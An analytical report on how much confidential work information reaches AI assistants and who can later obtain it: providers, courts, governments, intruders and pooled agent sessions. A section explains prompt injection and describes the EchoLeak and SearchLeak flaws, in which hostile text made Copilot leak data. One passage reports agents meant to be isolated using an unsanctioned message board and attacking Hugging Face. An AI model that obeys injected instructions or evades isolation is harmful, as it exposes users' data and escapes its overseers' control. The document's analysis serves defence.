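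Firms' estimates of how much ChatGPT use goes through personal accounts vary a lot. LayerX reports 62 percent of conversations and Cyberhaven reports 32 percent of usage, perhaps because their customers have different policies. It also isn't clear how much of this use is for work, since the figures might include an employee asking a personal account for a recipe at lunch.

Some company accounts offer less control than they seem to. LayerX found that 14.39 percent of conversations under a company identity ran on a personal licence. These make up 7.6 percent of all conversations (0.5289 × 0.1439) and bring the total share outside company licences to about 55 percent. LayerX says providers train on this data, but consumer users can refuse, and Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had.

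Harmonic's data are more useful for studying secrecy because they cover sensitive prompts specifically. About 26 percent of these prompts went to the free version of ChatGPT, according to SC Media. An employer's site exclusions and confidentiality labels can do little to protect a merger plan that someone has pasted into a personal account.

### Three million records "accessed"

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) found that Copilot accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per organization among Concentric's customers in the first half of 2025. Concentric sells software that finds and protects sensitive data, including data that Copilot can open.

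The report doesn't define "accessed". It also gives an average of just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organization, or about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. The model probably didn't read a thousand records to answer an ordinary question. If it read ten each time, the interactions would cover at most about 30,000 records, or 1 percent of the three million. The three million may instead count records that Copilot searched through, or records that its users had permission to open.

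The difference matters for the fractions in F because records that Copilot could open belong in a, the share within reach, while d covers only what entered a context window. If 30,000 records entered a context window, using three million for d would overstate it a hundredfold. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) changes "accessed" to "has access to" in its headline, which may well be closer to what Concentric measured. But the article gives the three million as about 55 percent of all files shared externally, a percentage Concentric gives for a different three million records.

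Concentric's averages have other flaws. The company removed outliers and also dropped values below 1,000, which raises the averages. It assumed that customers with values that low had already fixed the problem.

The report also doesn't give the total number of records an organization holds, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Ten million duplicates are about a quarter of the total, which implies 40 million records, and seven million stale records are about 12 percent, which implies 58 million. The records Copilot accessed would then be 5 to 8 percent of the total. Their share of the sensitive records would be higher, but Concentric doesn't say how many of those there are.

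### What IT leaders report

ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, commissioned a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe. *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 29 percent of respondents said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data that the tools should not have accessed. Yet 93 percent were confident that their controls could support responsible AI use, though only 51 percent had finished an organization-wide review of those controls after turning on Microsoft's AI tools.

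The survey shows that many companies have had such incidents, but not how often they happen. A company where Copilot once found a salary list counts the same as one where this happens weekly. The leaders can also report only the incidents they know about, and employees who come across a merger plan while asking Copilot about their office may not tell the IT department.

Netskope counts incidents in which an AI service returns information that the user or agent isn't authorized to access. These rose from an average of 12 per organization to 31 over the past year, according to *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026). Netskope records more than nine times as many violations in which data goes from the company to the AI service. Its software can recognize an unauthorized answer only if the company has defined who is authorized. If someone has mistakenly shared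 a merger folder with the whole company, an answer that reveals its contents may not break any rule.

Surveys of employees give much higher numbers. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, which sells tools for managing employees' security behaviour, polled 6,500 people in seven countries. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43 percent said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools. This is consistent with only one or two percent of prompts containing sensitive information, since someone who shares it once a year would still answer yes. The respondents also decided for themselves what was sensitive.

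### A weekly estimate

The number of sensitive work messages that people send in a week is

V = M × w × s

where M is the number of messages, w is the share that concern work, and s is the share of work messages that contain something sensitive. For ChatGPT's consumer plans in mid-2025, M was 18 billion and w about 0.27, so people sent about 4.9 billion work messages a week. With Netskope's 1.2 percent for s, V is about 60 million. With Cyberhaven's 39.7 percent, it is about 1.9 billion.

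ChatGPT reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. If each of them still sends about 26 messages a week, M is now about 31 billion. The work share may have continued to fall, so the low estimate assumes 15 percent:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a week | 31 billion | 31 billion | 31 billion |
| Work share | 15% | 27% | 27% |
| Sensitive share | 1.2% (Netskope) | 4.4% (Harmonic) | 39.7% (Cyberhaven) |
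| Sensitive work messages a week | 56 million | 370 million | 3.3 billion |

The high estimate is about 60 times the low one, mostly because they use different values of s. Even the middle column applies a rate from monitored companies to people on consumer plans, many of whom work for small firms or for themselves.

The estimate leaves out business plans and assistants other than ChatGPT. The second omission may matter less than it seems, because ChatGPT accounted for 44 percent of the prompts and 71 percent of the data exposures in Harmonic's analysis of 22 million workplace prompts from 2025 (SecurityBrief US, *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk*, 2026). A bigger gap is the material that assistants retrieve themselves, because no published figure shows how many sensitive passages this adds to context windows each week.

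The middle estimate of 370 million sensitive messages to ChatGPT a week equals about 0.7 percent of all business email, with a range from 0.1 to 6.6 percent. This assumes that 500 million people each send 20 work emails on each of five days, or 50 billion a week. These are round assumptions, not measurements. But most emails aren't sensitive either. If emails contain sensitive material as often as work prompts do, people send ChatGPT about one sensitive message for every six sensitive emails, because they send it 8.3 billion work messages a week, compared with 50 billion emails. That would be a large flow to a single company from a product that launched in late 2022.

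Employees paste very little compared with what companies have stored. Netskope's average of 223 incidents a month per organization comes to about 2,700 a year. For an organization of the size implied by Concentric's figures, that is one incident a year for every 15,000 to 22,000 stored records. The comparison is rough because Netskope and Concentric have different customers, but it suggests that pasting alone would expose very little of a company's archive. An assistant that searches the archive could expose far more.

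### Why volume is a poor guide to decisive secrets

Most of the sensitive information these firms count could not give one company or state a decisive advantage over another. Personal data, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, appears in 5.81 percent of the conversations LayerX examined, or about 90 percent of the sensitive ones. A conversation that includes a customer's phone number counts the same as one that includes the price of a merger.

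Counts of sensitive information may miss a negotiating price such as "we would go to forty," because it lacks the recognizable format of a card number. Akamai points out that traditional data loss prevention matches known text and patterns, while employees now give AI tools fragments and context in ordinary conversation. A strategically decisive secret may therefore be more likely to go unnoticed than a phone number.

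Suppose the firm with the merger plan sends 18,000 prompts a month and its software flags 223 of them, one of which contains the plan. If training persuades employees to stop pasting customer data and the number of flagged prompts falls to 50, the firm will report a 78 percent improvement even though the plan is still just as exposed. The plan will be much safer if the twelve people on the deal team stop using assistants for the deal, though the number of flagged prompts will hardly change.

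The habits of those twelve people therefore matter more than the average employee's. LayerX found that 18 percent of employees use AI in a given week. If the deal team were typical and its members' habits were independent, the chance that at least one of them uses AI weekly would be 1 − 0.82^12, or about 91 percent. The real chance may be higher, because Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in highly paid professions are especially likely to use ChatGPT for work. But lawyers and bankers on a deal may have strict instructions not to put its details into AI tools. Workforce averages can't show which effect is stronger.

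A light user can also do more damage than a heavy one. The median AI user in LayerX's data had 12 conversations, while the top 5 percent had at least 144 each. Akamai advises companies to concentrate on this top group, which makes sense for reducing the total amount of sensitive information shared. But a heavy user in customer support may never see anything a competitor would pay for, while the minister's aide revealed her negotiating limit in a single request.

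In early 2026, news outlets reported that a U.S. official had put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's networks, into a public AI tool. According to Akamai, the documents weren't classified but included sensitive operational information, and the official was highly trained and doing routine analysis. Harmonic counted 4,400 sensitive files put into AI tools in the second quarter of 2025.

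## Who else can obtain what assistants have read

Giving an assistant access to a secret can also give a human institution access to it, even if no AI system ever uses the secret. When a minister's aide asks an assistant to shorten a briefing note, the provider receives a copy of the note and may keep it after the assistant has answered. The model may only repeat the minister's negotiating limit in its summary, but the provider's staff, a court, a government or an intruder might later obtain the copy and learn the limit from it.

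### What providers keep

How long the copy lasts depends mostly on the kind of account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* give the terms for consumers. Businesses often use an API instead, which lets their own software send requests to a model. OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* give the API terms. Some businesses get zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after processing a request.

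| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without the user's identity if the user allows training |
| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Zero retention | For approved customers, with exceptions for some features | By agreement; on the most capable models, only for eligible customers and for a limited time |
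| Text that may break the rules | Longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm | For consumers, up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years |

OpenAI's zero retention does not cover its API services for agents, uploaded files and vector stores, and OpenAI keeps that material until the customer deletes it. A company that wants a model to search its own records may need these features. If an agent sends data to an outside service, that service's retention terms apply.

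OpenAI says that after a user disconnects a mailbox, data from the mailbox stays in any saved chat that used it until the user deletes the chat.

Shorter retention limits how much a thief or a court could obtain on a given day. The number of a company's sensitive prompts on file is about the number it sends each month multiplied by the number of months the provider keeps each one. At Netskope's average of 223 a month, 30-day retention leaves about 220 on file, while Gemini's default of 18 months for personal accounts would leave about 4,000.

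But 30-day deletion protects a secret much less if people keep mentioning it. If the merger team tells an assistant the price every week for five months, the provider has a copy throughout. The provider deletes the last copy a month after the team stops, when the companies may already have announced the deal.

### Provider staff and automated review

Software usually checks this text for misuse before any employee sees it. The software looks for harmful activity rather than valuable secrets, so it is unlikely to flag a merger plan and more likely to flag a laboratory's research on hacking.

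In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero retention on older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, become visible only across many requests. By default, the company's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. These controls on staff are substantial, but spies would still want to steal the stored conversations.

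*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that many customers objected and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. Anthropic responded by announcing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers must separately choose this storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

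Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period, including for models released in November 2026. Eligible customers can have zero retention on some of these models while they wait for the new system, but Anthropic may withdraw that option.

OpenAI describes a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). An automated system looks for misuse across related requests but reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff, who don't see the text unless the customer shares it. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on a particular model, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the system flags.

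### The customer's own logs

A company may keep a second copy of its employees' questions to an assistant and the assistant's answers. According to Collab365 Spaces, administrators can search Copilot prompts, responses and citations through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, and decide how long to keep them.

Suppose a member of the deal team asks Copilot to summarize the merger plan. An administrator outside the team could find the summary by searching the log for "Larkfield", though this may give them little extra access if they can already search the original files. The log also helps protect secrets, because the company can use it to find out which employees learned of the merger by asking Copilot about their office. But someone has to guard the log as carefully as the plan, and customers who move a provider's monitoring data into their own cloud will have more to guard.

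### Court orders

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, news organizations wanted to study how ChatGPT used their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI failed to get the order overturned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

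According to OpenAI's chief operating officer, the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero retention (Lightcap 2025, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*). It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans or to zero-retention services, where OpenAI had no text to preserve. Employees who used personal accounts for work therefore lost a protection they would have had on many employers' accounts.

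Suppose the aide had asked ChatGPT to shorten the briefing note in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day. He would have expected OpenAI to erase it by late July, but under the order OpenAI would have had to keep the shortened note, including the minister's limit.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. In October 2025, OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

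In another order, Wang told OpenAI to give the other side 20 million user conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only part of it, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

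OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account, describes removing or masking personal details and restricting what the Times could copy. It also says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million in another case.

The sample of 20 million conversations might include about 113,000 that contain work secrets. In mid-2024, about 47 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned work, and Netskope's later data imply that about 1.2 percent of work prompts are sensitive. The estimate applies both rates to the whole sample. It is rough because both rates are per message, and a conversation often has several messages.

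Removing names protects people's privacy better than it protects business secrets. A conversation about buying a steelmaker for forty dollars a share may identify the deal without naming anybody. However, the news organizations' lawyers are looking for copied articles. The conversations were also more than a year old when Stein ruled, so most merger prices in them would have lost their value, though a description of a training method might still be useful to a competitor.

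In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Legal privilege

Bradley Heppner, an executive, used Claude to prepare reports on his defence after he learned that prosecutors were investigating him. They later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, but Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that it did not (Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*).

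Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' chats and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff considered Heppner's purpose a closer question, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. For much the same reason, Rakoff rejected a separate protection for materials that lawyers prepare for a case. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

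Heppner had also typed in things his lawyers had told him. Rakoff held that even if the information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On Rakoff's reasoning, if a finance chief pastes a lawyer's memo about a merger's weaknesses into a personal chatbot account, a shareholder who sues over the merger might be able to obtain the memo, even though the law would have protected it before it was pasted.

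Other courts may not follow Rakoff, who himself declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that another court reached the opposite conclusion on the same day in Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan case about a person without a lawyer who used ChatGPT. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help that AI tools can provide.

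Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he also left open whether a non-public AI tool would change the analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning extends to some business services.

Zero retention at Anthropic would not have kept these documents from prosecutors, because the FBI took them from Heppner.

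### Government requests

Governments can also ask the provider directly. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows disclosure only through valid legal process or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. The companies separate requests for content, such as prompts and answers, from requests for account details, such as a name or email address. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the same report for late 2025, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*:

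| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10 led to disclosure) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 received | 620 received | 28 received |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, from a very low base. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one for every 9.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. But investigators choose specific accounts, so this average understates the risk to the people they are investigating.

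These counts don't fully cover intelligence agencies. Anthropic reports US national security requests only as a range and after a year's delay, and for 2024 the range was 0 to 99. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can request content as well as account details. If the minister is negotiating her steel tariff with the United States and her aide uses an American assistant, the other side could therefore have a legal way to obtain her limit. The reports contain no evidence that this has happened.

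Anthropic notifies users about requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids this or the situation is extraordinary, and it encourages agencies to ask the customer first. In civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) also promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where legally possible and appropriate. A user who is notified may be able to object in court, but a ministry that gets no warning may keep negotiating without realizing that the other side knows its limit.

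### Intruders and hostile text

An intruder who can trick an assistant into sending data out may not need to break into the provider's storage. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives the user's request and the outside text together and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. If it follows the hostile instructions, it may disclose whatever else it can access in that session.

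In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A hostile email could make Copilot leak data even if the user clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

The security firm Varonis discovered SearchLeak, a flaw that let attackers use Copilot to steal emails and authentication codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*. Microsoft has patched this flaw too. The OECD's AI-written entry describes it as already exploited but names no victim. The stolen codes could include those for two-factor sign-in (Okemwa 2026, *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility*), which might help an intruder enter other accounts.

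Permission trimming offers little protection against hostile text, because the assistant works with the victim's own permissions. If the victim is on the deal team, the assistant can access the merger plan. Zero retention doesn't help either, since the data leaves before the session ends. Each patch blocks one route, but other kinds of hostile text may still work.

### What encryption can protect

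Ordinary encryption protects text in transit and in storage. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes both protections. Someone who taps the network or steals a disk gets unreadable data. But if the provider holds the keys, it can still read the text, and a court can order it to hand over a readable copy.

If only the customer holds the keys, the provider's staff cannot read the stored text, and a court order to the provider may yield only encrypted data. The court could still order the customer to produce the text. The protection also depends on who can use the keys and when. In one arrangement for customers who lose zero retention, OpenAI stores their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception seems to imply that OpenAI could decrypt the text if it had to.

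Customer-held keys also don't keep the text encrypted while the model processes it. The model needs readable text, so some system has to decrypt the merger plan first. The readable copy is then in the memory of a computer that the provider usually operates.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the text at this stage. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory that the computer's operator cannot inspect, and produces a signed record of the software running there. The customer's device checks this record against a list of approved software. If it matches, the device sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the isolated area can decrypt it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a similar aim and uses Apple's own hardware.

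This can keep a dishonest employee from copying the plan out of memory, and the provider from secretly switching to software that saves every prompt. The customer still has to trust the chip and the approved software. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated such protections several times, and the isolation doesn't stop the approved software from writing logs.

The model still reads the plan inside the isolated area and can act on it. If the aide's assistant runs there and follows an instruction in a hostile email, it can send the minister's limit to the attacker over a properly encrypted connection.

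## Whether separate sessions add up to one knower

A provider may store the conversations of millions of people, but no single session of its model has read them all. Sessions share the model's parameters but not the text each one reads. If a buyer's lawyer and a seller's lawyer use the same assistant, one session may contain the highest price the buyer would pay and another the lowest price the seller would accept, but neither session can compare the two.

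Whether such copies amount to one knower depends on how information can pass between them. This also affects p, the fraction of kept secrets that one knower could learn from the pooled information.

### A secret in five parts

Suppose a rival needs all five of these facts about the merger: the target, the price, the source of the money, the date, and what the board will do if the target refuses. If each session has a 0.2 chance of holding each fact, independently of the others, the chance that a given session holds all five is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000.

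Pooling changes this quickly. If n sessions combine what they have, the chance that they hold all five parts between them is

(1 − 0.8^n)^5

The chance that ten sessions together contain the whole secret is about 57 percent, although the chance that at least one of them contains all of it is 0.3 percent. With twenty sessions, the combined chance rises to about 94 percent.

The independence assumption is usually wrong, because permissions tend to cover all five parts or none. Suppose a quarter of the sessions belong to people who can open the merger folder, and each of those sessions reads any given part with probability 0.8. The other sessions read nothing from the folder. A given part still turns up in 20 percent of all sessions, but the chance that one session holds all five is now 0.25 × 0.8^5, or about 8 percent, which is 256 times the earlier figure. Real companies are probably closer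 to this second case. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that companies commonly control access to their huge document collections through a fairly small number of groups.

A company can also move the number the other way by giving each part to a different team. If each team runs a fifth of the sessions, every part is still in 20 percent of sessions, but no session has two of them. Pooling would matter most to this company, because in the company with one merger folder, a single session on the deal team may already have everything.

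### Five paths

| Path | What crosses | How much | How fast | Who must allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store or memory | Notes, files and saved results | Whatever sessions write there | In time for the next session | The user, or the organization that runs the store |
| Messages between agents | Whatever one agent sends another | Pages of text at a time | Seconds | Whoever connects the agents |
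| Coordinating agent | Documents, or reports from other agents | As much as fits in its context window | Minutes or hours | Somebody whose permissions cover all the material |
| Analysis by the provider | By design, topics and counts | Very little about any one conversation | In batches, after the conversations | The provider, within its terms and contracts |
| Training on conversations | Changes to the model's parameters | At most a few bits per parameter | When the next model comes out | The provider, and users where they can refuse |

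### Shared stores

Persistent memory already carries information between sessions on the same account. A company can also have the agents of several departments share one memory store, so that they don't repeat each other's work.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) shows how this can defeat permissions. A finance agent uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers and saves the list. The list contains no incomes, so a system that checks only the content of saved items will give it to a marketing agent, even though the marketing department isn't allowed to see income data. In the paper's experiments, memory checked this way leaked across departments at a rate of 18.8 to 25.5 percent.

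Sangaraju and Vissa's remedy is to save, with each result, a record of the data columns used to produce it. An agent gets the result only if it is allowed to see all those columns. This reduced leakage to zero and preserved about 82 percent of the reuse that makes shared memory worthwhile. But Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that the zero follows from the design and is not an independent finding. It holds only if the records are nearly complete, and their trial with real agents consisted of nine exchanges. The check also misses derived labels. If finance saves a "premium" tag that depends on income without naming it, marketing can still learn roughly who is rich.

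A merger could leak the same way. A legal agent saves a note that a closing date has moved, a finance agent saves the size of a new loan, and a third agent retrieves both. Permission trimming would prevent this only if each note kept the permissions of the documents it came from.

### Messages between agents

Agents that can write to each other don't need a common store, but they are surprisingly bad at putting scattered facts together.

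In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for each task among 2 to 100 copies of one model. A simple task was to find the largest number across all the copies' lists, and a hard one was to sort all the numbers. Groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 copies, the best of the three models tested, reached the right answer 36.9 percent of the time on average. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded. A single copy with all the data did much better, so the tasks were not the main obstacle. The copies sent each other plenty of information, and Liu and colleagues conclude that they failed mostly at combining it.

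Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found nearly the opposite problem in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In each of their 65 tasks, every agent gets shared facts that favor a wrong choice and private facts that favor the right one. In one task, four agents decide where people should go in an emergency. Only one agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither agent is told that the others have different information.

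Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Before anyone mentioned the other facts, the groups tended to settle on the option favored by the facts they all had. In another test, on 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. So these agents could combine the facts well enough once somebody had stated them.

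The two results are consistent if some material is harder to combine than other material. Sorting thousands of numbers by exchanging messages is hard. A merger plan in five parts is much more like the bridge and the dam, since anyone who sees all five facts in one place can use them. Keeping this kind of secret depends on whether the agents state what they have.

Agents that wanted to assemble a secret would probably do better than the groups in either study, because they would know that the parts were scattered and could ask for them. Telling the GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on three of the tasks from 23 percent or less to 47 percent. A short procedure in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason against the leading option raised three models' accuracy to between 73 and 80 percent. Silo-Bench also scores the share of all copies that get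 the answer, but a secret is exposed once a single copy has it. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, though Li and colleagues found that neither size nor individual reasoning ability reliably predicted how well a model's copies pooled facts.

Larger groups of agents seem to be worse at pooling information, at least without a procedure. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents and by less than one point in groups of seven. Human groups have similar trouble, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026). They talked much more about what everybody knew than about what only one member knew, and solved fewer problems as a result.

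Messages between agents can still carry secrets that never appear in the final answer. Sangaraju and Vissa report that, in a benchmark called AgentLeak, these messages leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for final outputs. A company that checks only what its agents tell the user would miss much of this leakage.

Agents can also exchange messages without anyone's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents that should have been isolated used an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

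### A coordinating agent

The simplest way to avoid these failures is to give one agent access to everything. It can open the documents itself or send other agents to read them and report back. The merger's five parts would fit in its context window many times over.

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the agent with all the facts was right more than twice as often as the groups. Adding a coordinator that just summarized the discussion each round helped less, raising accuracy to only 24 percent with GPT-4.1 and to 71 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned, so a good coordinator has to open the files or ask for what is missing.

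In a company, the chief executive could probably authorize such an agent, and an executive who wants one weekly briefing on legal, finance and engineering has an ordinary reason to do it. A company that had carefully split its merger plan among five teams would then have put the plan back together for the briefing. Authorizing an agent across companies is much harder because nobody has authority over both the buyer's and the seller's files, though an adviser who works for many firms comes closest.

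### What a provider can learn from all its conversations

A provider does have the text of both sides' conversations, at least for as long as it keeps them. The best-documented attempt to learn from such text in bulk is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works like this:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
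2. Software turns the answers into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see the clusters and their sizes, so they might learn what percentage of users want help with merger documents, but not which companies are merging. Tamkin and colleagues count information about a specific organization as private, even if it names no person. In a check on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

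The deal team's secret would almost certainly be lost in this process. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 chats or users as an example of the minimum for a cluster, and only twelve people know about the merger. Their chats would survive, if at all, as part of a large cluster about corporate deals. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the system can't find rare events, even very important ones. Still, *CLIOPATRA* is a study of how to extract private information from summaries like these, so it would be unwise to assume that only harmless totals get through.

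However, this limit comes from the safeguards, not the underlying method. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic discovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) points out that no single conversation in the network broke the rules. By analyzing the conversations together, the company found a network that the assistant had not detected in any single session.

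Cost is no longer much of a barrier to reading everything, either. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, and assuming five messages per conversation, a provider could process the 31 billion messages that people may now send ChatGPT each week for about $3 million. Someone who controlled such a system could replace the question about what the user wanted with one about unannounced mergers, and ask for names. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. Its published research also excludes business customers, though a plan pasted into a personal account could be in the sample.

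Outsiders get much less access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each study about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The groups could write their own questions but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Legal and privacy reviews of every dataset slowed the work. The system still dropped small clusters, according to Anthropic's appendix on the pilot. For these researchers, p was close to zero for any particular company's secret, though it could be far higher for an authorized investigator inside Anthropic.

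### Training on conversations

Training is the only one of the five paths that could put a secret into every session at once, including a rival's. Providers can train on some consumer chats, depending on their terms and the user's settings. But a model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room with random text. Each item in their data was a string of 64 tokens, chosen at random from a list of 2,048. Specifying such a string takes 64 × log2(2,048), or 704 bits. No rule can predict random text, so if a trained model makes a string shorter to describe, the model must have stored part of it. The amount stored is

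mem(x, θ) = H(x) − H(x | θ)

H(x) is the number of bits needed to describe the string x, and H(x | θ) is the number needed when the model θ is available to help. If a string takes 704 bits alone and 304 with the model, the model holds 400 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over whole datasets. The total rose as they added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

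For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives a ceiling of 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity tests had about 20 million parameters, one fifty-thousandth as many. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the conditions. Earlier work that Morris and colleagues cite found about 2, which would mean 250 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up, which would mean 100 gigabytes. These are all amounts that training achieved, so a better method might store more.

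A week of chat text is far larger. If each of 31 billion messages has 1,000 characters, they take up 31 terabytes, about 70 times the ceiling. The actual gap is smaller, since ordinary language is much more predictable than random strings. But even if each character carries only one bit of new information, the week's chats contain about 3.9 terabytes, almost nine times what the model could hold. The same parameters also have to store everything else the model learns.

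On the earlier middle estimate, about 370 million of those weekly messages contain something sensitive. At one bit per character, they would take up 46 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of the ceiling, so a model could hold a whole week's secrets if training somehow selected them and discarded the recipes and homework. But training rewards a model for predicting all the text, and a merger price that occurs once contributes almost nothing to that reward.

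When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than the models had the capacity to memorize, the models kept less about individual passages and more about patterns that many passages share. With enough data, a model could complete passages from its training set no more often than passages it had never seen. A model trained on the banker's chat might therefore complete "I would go to forty" with "dollars a share", because bankers often talk that way, but if asked what the bidder would pay for Larkfield, it would probably have to guess.

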